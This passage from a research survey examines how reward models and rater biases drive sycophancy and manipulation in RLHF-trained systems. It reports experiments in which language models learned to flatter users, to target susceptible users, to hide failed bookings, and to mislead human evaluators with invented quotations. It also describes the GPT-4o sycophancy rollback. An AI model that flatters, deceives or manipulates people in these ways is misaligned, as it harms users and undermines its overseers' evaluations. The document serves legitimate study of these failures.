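This is weaker evidence about raters than about reward models. A small reward model may be unable to identify the right answer, so it could score a wrong one higher without having learned to reward agreement. The two sets of instructions could also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have partly rewarded a more encouraging tone. On the other hand, on the 60–70% of prompts where corrections scored higher, the reward models may still have given agreement a bonus that was too small to change the order.

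The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then used a different language model to generate N answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N sampling, applies more optimisation pressure as N grows. Agreement with the user's mistake rose with N where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative.

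The same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so some relationship was almost guaranteed. The useful finding is that a gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement:

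λ = (1/η) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(η × r̂) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty yields the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

In the short-story example, λ is 0.5. The two answers then have equal scores, and the policy keeps flattering 50% of the time. Under the true reward, it would flatter 12% of the time, but reaching that level would take a penalty of 1.5, equal to the full bonus. If the bonus were only 0.5, the formula would give no penalty, because training already reduces flattery, though by less than it should. The method therefore limits the damage from optimisation but does not recover the true reward.

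To apply the penalty, developers need to detect both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with a user who is right would make answers worse. Shapira and colleagues add that people often imply their views, which makes it hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but they have not tested their own minimal version in training.

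A penalty on one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

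A penalty for agreement could have similar side effects, such as increasing the pressure to sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even an evaluator who knows the true reward of every answer cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it. Developers have to examine what the newly trained policy writes and track several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

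### When the unwanted feature travels with quality

In the cases so far, the policy has learned an unwanted feature because raters liked it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes research that traces reliance on such features both to a direct bias towards them and to their correlation with real quality. The correlation can cause this reliance even when raters dislike the feature.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created an extreme example. They trained a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways, with roughly equal probability. Some answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", even when irrelevant. The others omitted the word but were unhelpful and harmful. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to each prompt as a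 preference pair.

In 41% of pairs, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. After training on these preferences, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%, whether the policy was trained with a reward model or directly on the preferences. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20% to 60%.

When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in a similar test, the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time. A label records which answer won but not why, so the fit had assigned the word some of the reward for the quality that accompanied it.

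The researchers also asked 20 people to choose the best and worst of four answers, and obtained usable choices for 993 prompts. In 36% of cases, the best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. The survey confirms that people would produce similarly lopsided data, but it does not show that they were indifferent to the word, because they never saw pairs of answers matched for quality.

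Misplaced credit in the reward model explains only part of the result. Four independently trained reward models all scored answers without "AI" higher in matched pairs, yet best-of-N sampling with these models still made the word more common. The sampling selected better answers, and this policy's better answers mentioned "AI". When the researchers made answers with and without "AI" similar in quality, the word did not become more common.

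Shapira and colleagues' first theorem also covers this case, because it applies to any feature that is positively correlated with the reward in the starting policy's answers. Suppose good answers mention "AI" and are worth 2, bad answers don't mention it and are worth 0, and raters subtract 0.2 for the mention. The good answers still score 1.8 points higher, so at η = 2 a policy that began with an even split would end up mentioning "AI" 97% of the time.

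The misplaced credit can also do harm when the policy doesn't already pair the word with quality. Hahm and colleagues used the skewed preferences to train two ordinary language models that had no such pairing. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the original one, which suggests that the original policy's pairing of the word with quality caused most of that increase.

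### What a rater model could have predicted

An accurate model of the raters' biases would have given GPT-4.1 a negative bonus for the word "AI". Judging by that bonus alone, one would have expected training to make the word rarer. The policy also had no influence incentive, because it earned its higher ratings with better answers. A perfectly Boltzmann-rational rater would have produced the same outcome.

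Fitting a bonus to the preference data could have made matters worse. If an analyst ignored quality and attributed the whole imbalance between 41% and 0.12% to the word, the estimated bonus would be about 5.8. The matched pairs imply a penalty of about 1.3. (The first figure is also inflated because each pair contained the best and worst of four answers.)

To predict the rise, an analyst would have needed to know which features occurred together in the policy's answers and how raters would score them. Matched pairs would have exposed the fault in the trained reward model, but the four independent reward models passed that test and still selected the unwanted word. An analyst can also sample many answers from the policy and see which features the high-scoring ones share.

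Hahm and colleagues deliberately built this strong link into their policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training would ever create one as strong. But with a weaker link, where answers mentioning "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling still raised their share from 11% to 33%.

### Optimising a fitted model of a person

Replacing people with a model of them may seem to remove any reason for a system to influence them. Everitt and colleagues relied on this idea when they proposed rewarding a recommender system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, as described earlier.

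Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the model of the user comes from. Developers commonly fit such models to past clicks by people who had seen recommended posts. If those posts changed people's opinions in ways that led them to click more, the fitted model predicts more clicks for posts of that kind, and a system that maximises the predictions learns to recommend them.

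The ordinary diagram does not show this connection, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. For each variable, they draw another node for the rule that determines it, such as how a user's opinions respond to posts. They then ask which rules would change if another rule did. With a model fitted to past clicks, the path is

how opinions respond to posts → how the model predicts clicks → which posts the system recommends

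The system would recommend different posts if people responded to posts differently. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence. By their definition, the agent here is the system together with its training process, because a trained system that no longer learns would not adapt. They conclude that an ordinary incentive diagram is reliable only if no rule, except those for decisions, depends on another rule. Everitt and colleagues probably meant to build the model in a different way that would avoid the problem, but their diagram looks the same in both cases.

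A reward model is also a fitted model of people, so the same reasoning applies to RLHF. No rater sees the policy's answers while the policy trains, so a diagram of that stage has no path through a rater's judgement. But in the short-story example at η = 2, the policy flatters 73% of the time if the earlier raters gave agreement a bonus of 1.5, and 12% of the time if they gave it none. To find the incentive to flatter, an analyst has to include the earlier step in which the raters' choices determined the reward.

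## Experiments on whether optimisers exploit human biases

When raters are biased, a policy may gain by influencing them, but it has to learn how. Researchers have looked for such exploitation in two settings. In some experiments, the system plans using an explicit model of how people respond, fitted to behavioural data. In others, it receives only ratings and learns by trial and error what scores well.

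The planning experiments show how far an optimiser can steer people when it has an accurate model of them. The ratings-only experiments test whether ordinary training leads to exploitation without such a model, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Steering choices with a fitted model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began with data from 484 people who had played a game. On each trial, a player picked the left or right square and saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next, to predict each choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards.

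They then froze this network and trained a reinforcement learner, the adversary, against it. Before each trial, the adversary chose whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it scored whenever the player picked a target square fixed in advance. The adversary then played against 157 new people, while the fitted network tracked each person's choices and gave the adversary an estimate of that person's state.

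These people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the fitted network. The researchers suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push a fitted model into situations its data never covered, where its predictions are poor.

In simulations, the adversary mostly rewarded the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that square. Once a player had settled on the target, occasional rewards were enough to keep them there. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the other square, which they had just left.

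A Boltzmann model that takes each square's reward to be its total payout predicts an even split for any β. However, players never saw what the other square would have paid, so their estimates came from a misleading sample. A model of false beliefs predicts the result, as it does for a rater who sees only a log file. The researchers also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Those players chose the target 73.4% of the time. People may therefore have favoured the target largely because they learned sensibly from what they were shown.

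In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. A model with a fixed β predicts the same number of errors in any order, while a fatigue model predicts that the order matters.

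The third task was a ten-round investment game. The adversary received triple whatever a person invested and chose how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Its success again depended on people's beliefs, in this case the expectation that past generosity would continue.

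In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed adversarial reward schedules in the first two kinds of task, using networks with four hidden units, which are small enough to inspect. They conclude that the adversary changes where a person's preference settles, rather than just nudging individual choices. In the two-square game, the settling point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds.

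People's earlier behaviour predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted were nearly indifferent between the options at the start. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's activity logs and flagging unusual drift as a sign of manipulation.

### Changing explanations to change decisions

The adversaries in these games controlled rewards or the order of events. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested a manipulation closer to changing how information is presented. Each participant made 15 decisions on one of four tasks: predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was biased, or judging whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI model gave a recommendation and scores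 showing how much each feature had contributed to it.

Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 272 people. They then used it to alter the explanation scores to make a chosen decision more likely. The case and the recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support the recommendation on balance.

One experiment used explanations altered to make people treat groups differently, for example by overestimating men's incomes and underestimating women's. In three tasks, people who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw standard ones, on one of two measures of fairness. The effect on toxicity judgements was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

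In another experiment, the researchers used the same fitted networks to steer people towards decisions likely to be correct. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity detection, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, but each person saw only one type and so could not compare the two.

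A Boltzmann model based only on the case and the recommendation predicts that changing the explanation won't change people's decisions. Adding a presentation bonus that depends on the explanation lets the model predict a change, and the fitted network is a flexible version of this second model. The network predicted only 65% of decisions in the text-bias task, yet the altered explanations still made people's decisions less fair. It didn't have to be very accurate because steering people on average mainly requires predicting which way the changes will push them.

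### Learning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a policy could find such weaknesses from ratings alone. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that is small by today's standards, and other language models played the users. The simulated rater scored each response out of ten from the user's perspective, according to the researchers' post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*. The researchers trained the policy on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

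Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles in all four settings. Different rater models explain why it paid:

| Setting | What the policy learned | Rater model that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | To encourage harmful plans | Agreement bonus larger than the loss in quality |
| Political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Agreement bonus |
| Booking assistance | To hide failed bookings or steer users away from booking | False beliefs, because users can't see what the system did |
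| Advice on risky choices | To leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions | Ratings that depend on what the user does next |

The booking assistant's lies are an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Feedback from a Boltzmann rater who knew the true value of each response would not have encouraged any of these behaviours. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its simulated users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful action.

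The researchers then made most of the therapy users resistant to this kind of influence. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

In the short-story example, suppose the honest answer is worth 2 and the flattering answer 1, and 2% of users add a bonus of 1.5 for flattery. Always being honest earns an average rating of 2, always flattering earns 1.03, and flattering only the susceptible users earns 2.01. A rater model that applied the average bonus of 0.03 to every user would wrongly predict honest answers throughout, even though its average is correct.

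Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to change the policy's behaviour in therapy conversations, even when this data made up to 75% of the training set. But it made the policy look less harmful on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

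Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful policies. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

These experiments show that training can find a weakness that researchers have built into a simulated rater, but not how many real users have that weakness. A simulator can also behave differently from the people it represents. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a general model of human choice, on a game in which the better of two options changes halfway through. When Centaur generated its own choices, they did not match human behaviour, and in some runs it kept repeating the same choice. An optimiser trained against such a simulator could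 learn to exploit faults that people don't share.

### Testing human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or write programs, then asked real people to check outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

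People supplied only the final judgements. During training, a reward model scored the answers, and programs received reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
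| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

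A Boltzmann evaluator with a fixed β, whose approval depended only on correctness, would have accepted wrong outputs equally often before and after training. If β had fallen, it would have accepted more of them, but never more than half. In the question-answering results, people accepted wrong outputs more than half the time, so the arguments must have pushed them towards the wrong answer. In the programming result, they accepted wrong outputs less than half the time, and the trained model's incorrect programs were more complex and harder to read, so confusion alone could explain the increase.

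A false-belief model fits the question-answering results better. Evaluators didn't have time to check everything in the passage, and the trained policy gave them more convincing invented quotations and selective evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, evaluators' approval of outputs and their acceptance of wrong ones rose much less, if at all.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the experiment's code cut the passages short before giving them to the policy. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened passages. The reward model did not see the passage. When they re-ran the original set-up, the trained policies gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

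Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw any sign of reward hacking, which they defined as learned reward rising while accuracy falls. When they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though reward hacking didn't return.

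Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a post about the same re-examination. They argue that many companies without the largest computing budgets also have to shorten inputs. They add that hiding the passage from the task-specific reward model reproduces the situation of real people, who can't check a long document for every answer.

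The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, whatever the cause. But the policy usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to recognise it, so training could reward little besides persuasion. The result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF when both models have that information.

The re-run doesn't settle the question either. It covered only one of the three set-ups and included no human evaluators. In the original experiment, people were misled more often although accuracy hardly changed, so evaluators might also have been misled in the re-run, even though accuracy didn't fall.

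The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

After an update in April 2025, the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Real users' ratings contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

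OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A rater model with an agreement bonus predicts this shift. If users had been Boltzmann-rational, their ratings would have contained information about quality and random noise, but would not have systematically favoured flattery.

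The weight given to each signal also matters. In the short-story example, an unbiased signal puts the honest answer 1 point ahead, while biased users put the flattering answer 0.5 ahead. In a weighted average of the two, flattery scores higher once user ratings make up more than two thirds of the total. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those users may have shared the bias in the training ratings, so their approval may not have been an independent check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

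The episode is the best evidence here that real users' ratings can push a deployed system towards flattery, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

Later comparisons show that further training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the sycophancy rate rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, a version trained further on preference data. The rate fell roughly tenfold from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model but had different later training. Training a Mistral model specifically against sycophancy cut its rate from 28% to 2%. Training on preferences therefore does not inevitably produce the reward gaps in favour of agreement that Shapira and colleagues measured.

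Future experiments could also measure how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how well it works, since either could increase without the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Williams and colleagues mainly measured how often their policies behaved harmfully, while Wen and colleagues measured how often people were misled.

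### How the same model can protect or exploit people

An accurate model of people's biases can help a designer foresee exploitation, but it can also help an optimiser carry it out. By changing only the objective, Li and Yin used the same fitted networks to make decisions less fair and to make them more accurate. Dezfouli and colleagues also changed only the objective in the investment game. They trained a second adversary against the same model of investors to equalise the players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

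A designer could use such a model to train a simulated adversary and see which weaknesses it finds before real people use the system. But the test is reliable only if the model behaves like the people it represents. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary built for Q-learning against the network fitted to people, the network made the target choice 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% against the adversary built for that network. Against the latter adversary, Q-learning made the target choice only 55.2% of the time. A designer who tested that adversary on Q-learning alone could have concluded that it was nearly harmless, although real people made the target choice 70% of the time against it.

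Models of individual users increase the risk of exploitation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants, but warns that a system that models someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor persuasion to them. George and colleagues propose a method for identifying susceptible users, which a company could use to protect those users or to target them. Li and Yin recommend securing records of how people interact with AI systems, because anyone who has the records can fit a model of those people.

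Keeping a bias model from the policy would not be enough to prevent exploitation. Williams and colleagues trained a policy that learned from ratings and background cues to target susceptible users, without being given a model of their biases. Designers therefore have a reason to build bias models for testing, even if they never give them to a policy.

Filtering training data with a bias model can also lead the policy to learn forms of influence that the model doesn't cover. When the filter removed the booking assistant's lies about failed bookings, the assistant learned to discourage people from booking at all.

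## Why ratings alone cannot separate bias from preference

The short-story example stipulates that the honest answer is worth 2 and the flattering answer 1. Developers who collect ratings aren't given such values. They see only that raters chose the flattering answer 62% of the time, and have to work out how much of that came from what raters want and how much from bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's biases from its preferences, even with unlimited data.

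### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, so every pair of planner and reward function that would produce it fits the evidence equally well. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer adds nothing.

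Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit any behaviour:

- **Rational:** the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
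- **Anti-rational:** the person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent:** every action has a reward of 0, and the planner follows a fixed script.

These pairs describe people who always act the same way in the same situation, but similar accounts fit raters who choose flattery 62% of the time:

| Account of the raters | True reward of flattering answer minus honest answer | How they choose | Predicted choice of flattery |
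|---|---|---|---|
| They want the flattering answer | 0.5 | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 62% |
| They want the honest answer but tend to pick what they don't want | −0.5 | Boltzmann, β = −1 | 62% |
| They don't care | 0 | A fixed push of 0.5 towards flattery | 62% |
| They want the honest answer, but agreement sways them | −1 | β = 1, with a bonus of 1.5 for agreement | 62% |

A Bradley-Terry fit recovers only the sum of reward and bonus, so a developer could split that sum between the two in any way and still match the ratings.

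An AI system that mistakes a rater's bias for preference, or the reverse, can perform badly. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system does, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that this preference fails here, in three steps:

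1. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few short operations turn the behaviour into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner undo the reversal leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes very little code. The right account of a person and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

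A believable account is probably more complex than any of the three pairs, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one anchoring experiment the paper cites, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong present the claim about complexity as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a believable account.

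The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right account is one character long, so the paper considers only languages that can express its basic operations briefly. An appendix to the 2017 preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* adds that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

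If a model of ratings already gives each answer its own reward, adding a bias bonus for each answer adds parameters without improving the model's predictions. Any criterion that penalises extra parameters will therefore favour the standard model, which has no bias term.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a developer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

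A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, which is why Christiano writes of the error model that "it's the main affair". Engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy, but accuracy cannot identify the right error model, just as it cannot choose between the four accounts of the raters given above.

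He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He suggests that inferring goals this way may work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Judging whether a short program runs seems closer to driving, while judging advice about a short story involves more disagreement about what a good result would be.

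### Which wrong models do little harm

An imperfect model of raters may be good enough for developers if it leads to roughly the right reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's actions, and learning from ratings of answers to a single prompt is a simple case. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice but has unlimited data from people who choose in some other way.

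If the developer only needs the learned reward to identify the best option, the Boltzmann model works whenever people choose the best option more often than any other. If the learned reward has to rank every possible policy correctly, people must be Boltzmann-rational, although the algorithm can assume the wrong β. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no misspecification by either standard, which is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model.

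With a bonus of 0.5 for agreement, the honest answer still wins most comparisons, so the learned reward ranks it first. If the bonus rises to 1.5, the honest answer stops winning most comparisons and the guarantee no longer applies.

Errors lower in the ranking can matter even when the best answer is ranked first. Suppose there is also a vague answer with a true reward of 1.2 and no bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 for flattery, the learned rewards are 2 for the honest answer, 1.5 for the flattering one and 1.2 for the vague one. The flattering answer now ranks above the vague one, although its true reward is only 1. A policy trained with a KL penalty produces a mixture of answers, so it will flatter users more often than it should.

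Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure error in the inferred reward using a distance that ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, even a tiny departure from the assumed behaviour can lead to an error close to 1.

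This can happen when two answers are nearly tied. If the honest answer has a reward only 0.02 higher, raters choose it 50.5% of the time. A bias that lowers that rate by one percentage point, to 49.5%, reverses the learned ranking. The distance measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so it counts the reversal as a complete error even though choosing the wrong answer lowers the reward by only 0.02. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't give the typical size of the error.

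### Two readings of the same ratings

Two of the four accounts of the raters are especially plausible. Perhaps people who share their writing value encouragement, and the flattering answer really is better for them by 0.5. Or perhaps the flattering answer is worse for them by 1, and a bias of 1.5 in its favor makes it look better by 0.5.

| | Raters value encouragement | Raters are biased |
|---|---|---|
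| True advantage of the flattering answer | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bias towards it | 0 | 1.5 |
| How often raters choose it | 62% | 62% |
| Learned advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How often the trained policy flatters, at η = 2 | 73% | 73% |
| How often it would flatter under the true reward | 73% | 12% |
| Influence incentive | No | Yes |

A policy that seeks approval behaves the same way whether it is giving raters encouragement they value or exploiting their bias towards it. A causal influence diagram contains the same path through the rater's judgement in both cases, because the difference between them is what counts as a better output.

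Another appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* makes this dependence explicit in its definition of manipulation. An AI system overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret according to that function. Compared with always choosing the better answer, raters who choose flattery 62% of the time lose an average of 0.19 points if they value encouragement and 0.62 points if they are biased. An analyst therefore has to decide what raters want before calculating how badly a policy has served them.

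The appendix acknowledges that the definition has no neutral baseline, so a system that leaves an imperfect person alone also counts as overriding their reward function. A system built to minimise regret could therefore have reason to take decisions away from people.

### What experiments can add

Existing ratings may not even show how much flattery affects people's choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a user's expertise may influence both which responses they see and which they prefer. Suppose beginners' questions draw encouraging answers, and beginners also like encouragement more than experts do. A model fitted to everyone's ratings could then misjudge how encouragement affects either group.

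Developers can avoid this problem by assigning presentation at random. They could write the same critique of a story in a neutral tone and an encouraging one, then show raters one version at random beside the same rival answer. If the critique wins 27% of comparisons in the neutral tone and 62% in the encouraging one, the encouraging tone has added about 1.5 to the log-odds of the critique winning.

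The experiment measures the effect of tone but does not show whether that effect is an error. A writer may reasonably want criticism delivered kindly, and then tone is part of what makes the answer good. Calling tone "presentation" assumes that it is not, because presentation by definition leaves the true reward unchanged. Mindermann and Armstrong call a claim about someone's reward or planner a "normative assumption" when observation cannot supply it.

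*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares observing a user with intervening, in a model where the user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. In one version, the user has a fixed chance of misreading each result. For instance, if an option works 40% of the time and the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes, it seems to work 60% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really works 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users cannot be distinguished by their choices, however many are recorded.

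An observer can reveal confirmation bias by intervening to make a trusted option fail many times in a row. The more the modelled user trusts an option, the more likely they are to discount its failures, so a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing the option when an unbiased user would abandon it. The same test can miss a fixed bias. If a user overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly, forced failures affect them just as they would an unbiased user.

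The method works because the observer knows that the forced results are failures. For advice about a short story, someone would first have to decide what counts as failure. It could be a rejection from the magazine or a discouraged writer who never finishes another story.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

One proposal uses biases that psychologists have already identified. This works well for screen order, since few people think an answer is better because it appears first. A preference for agreement is harder to classify, because agreement sometimes does make an answer better. Horter and colleagues report that lowering β where they detect bias improves reward learning even when detection is imperfect. But someone still has to decide which patterns the detector should count as bias, and they acknowledge that some heuristics may help people by saving mental effort. Knowing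 that a bias exists also isn't enough to determine how strongly it affects a particular rater.

Developers could instead ask raters to reflect on their choices. If raters learned how much an encouraging tone had affected them and wished it hadn't, developers would have a good reason to treat the effect as bias. This still assumes that considered judgements should outrank immediate ones, though many people would accept that.

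The judgments people reach on reflection can be unstable too. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles for which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite research which found that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

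Examining how a person makes a decision might help when asking them about it does not. In an example from the preprint, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to find which calculation led to the call, but would have to know what the variables represented. The corresponding problem for a human brain is much harder.

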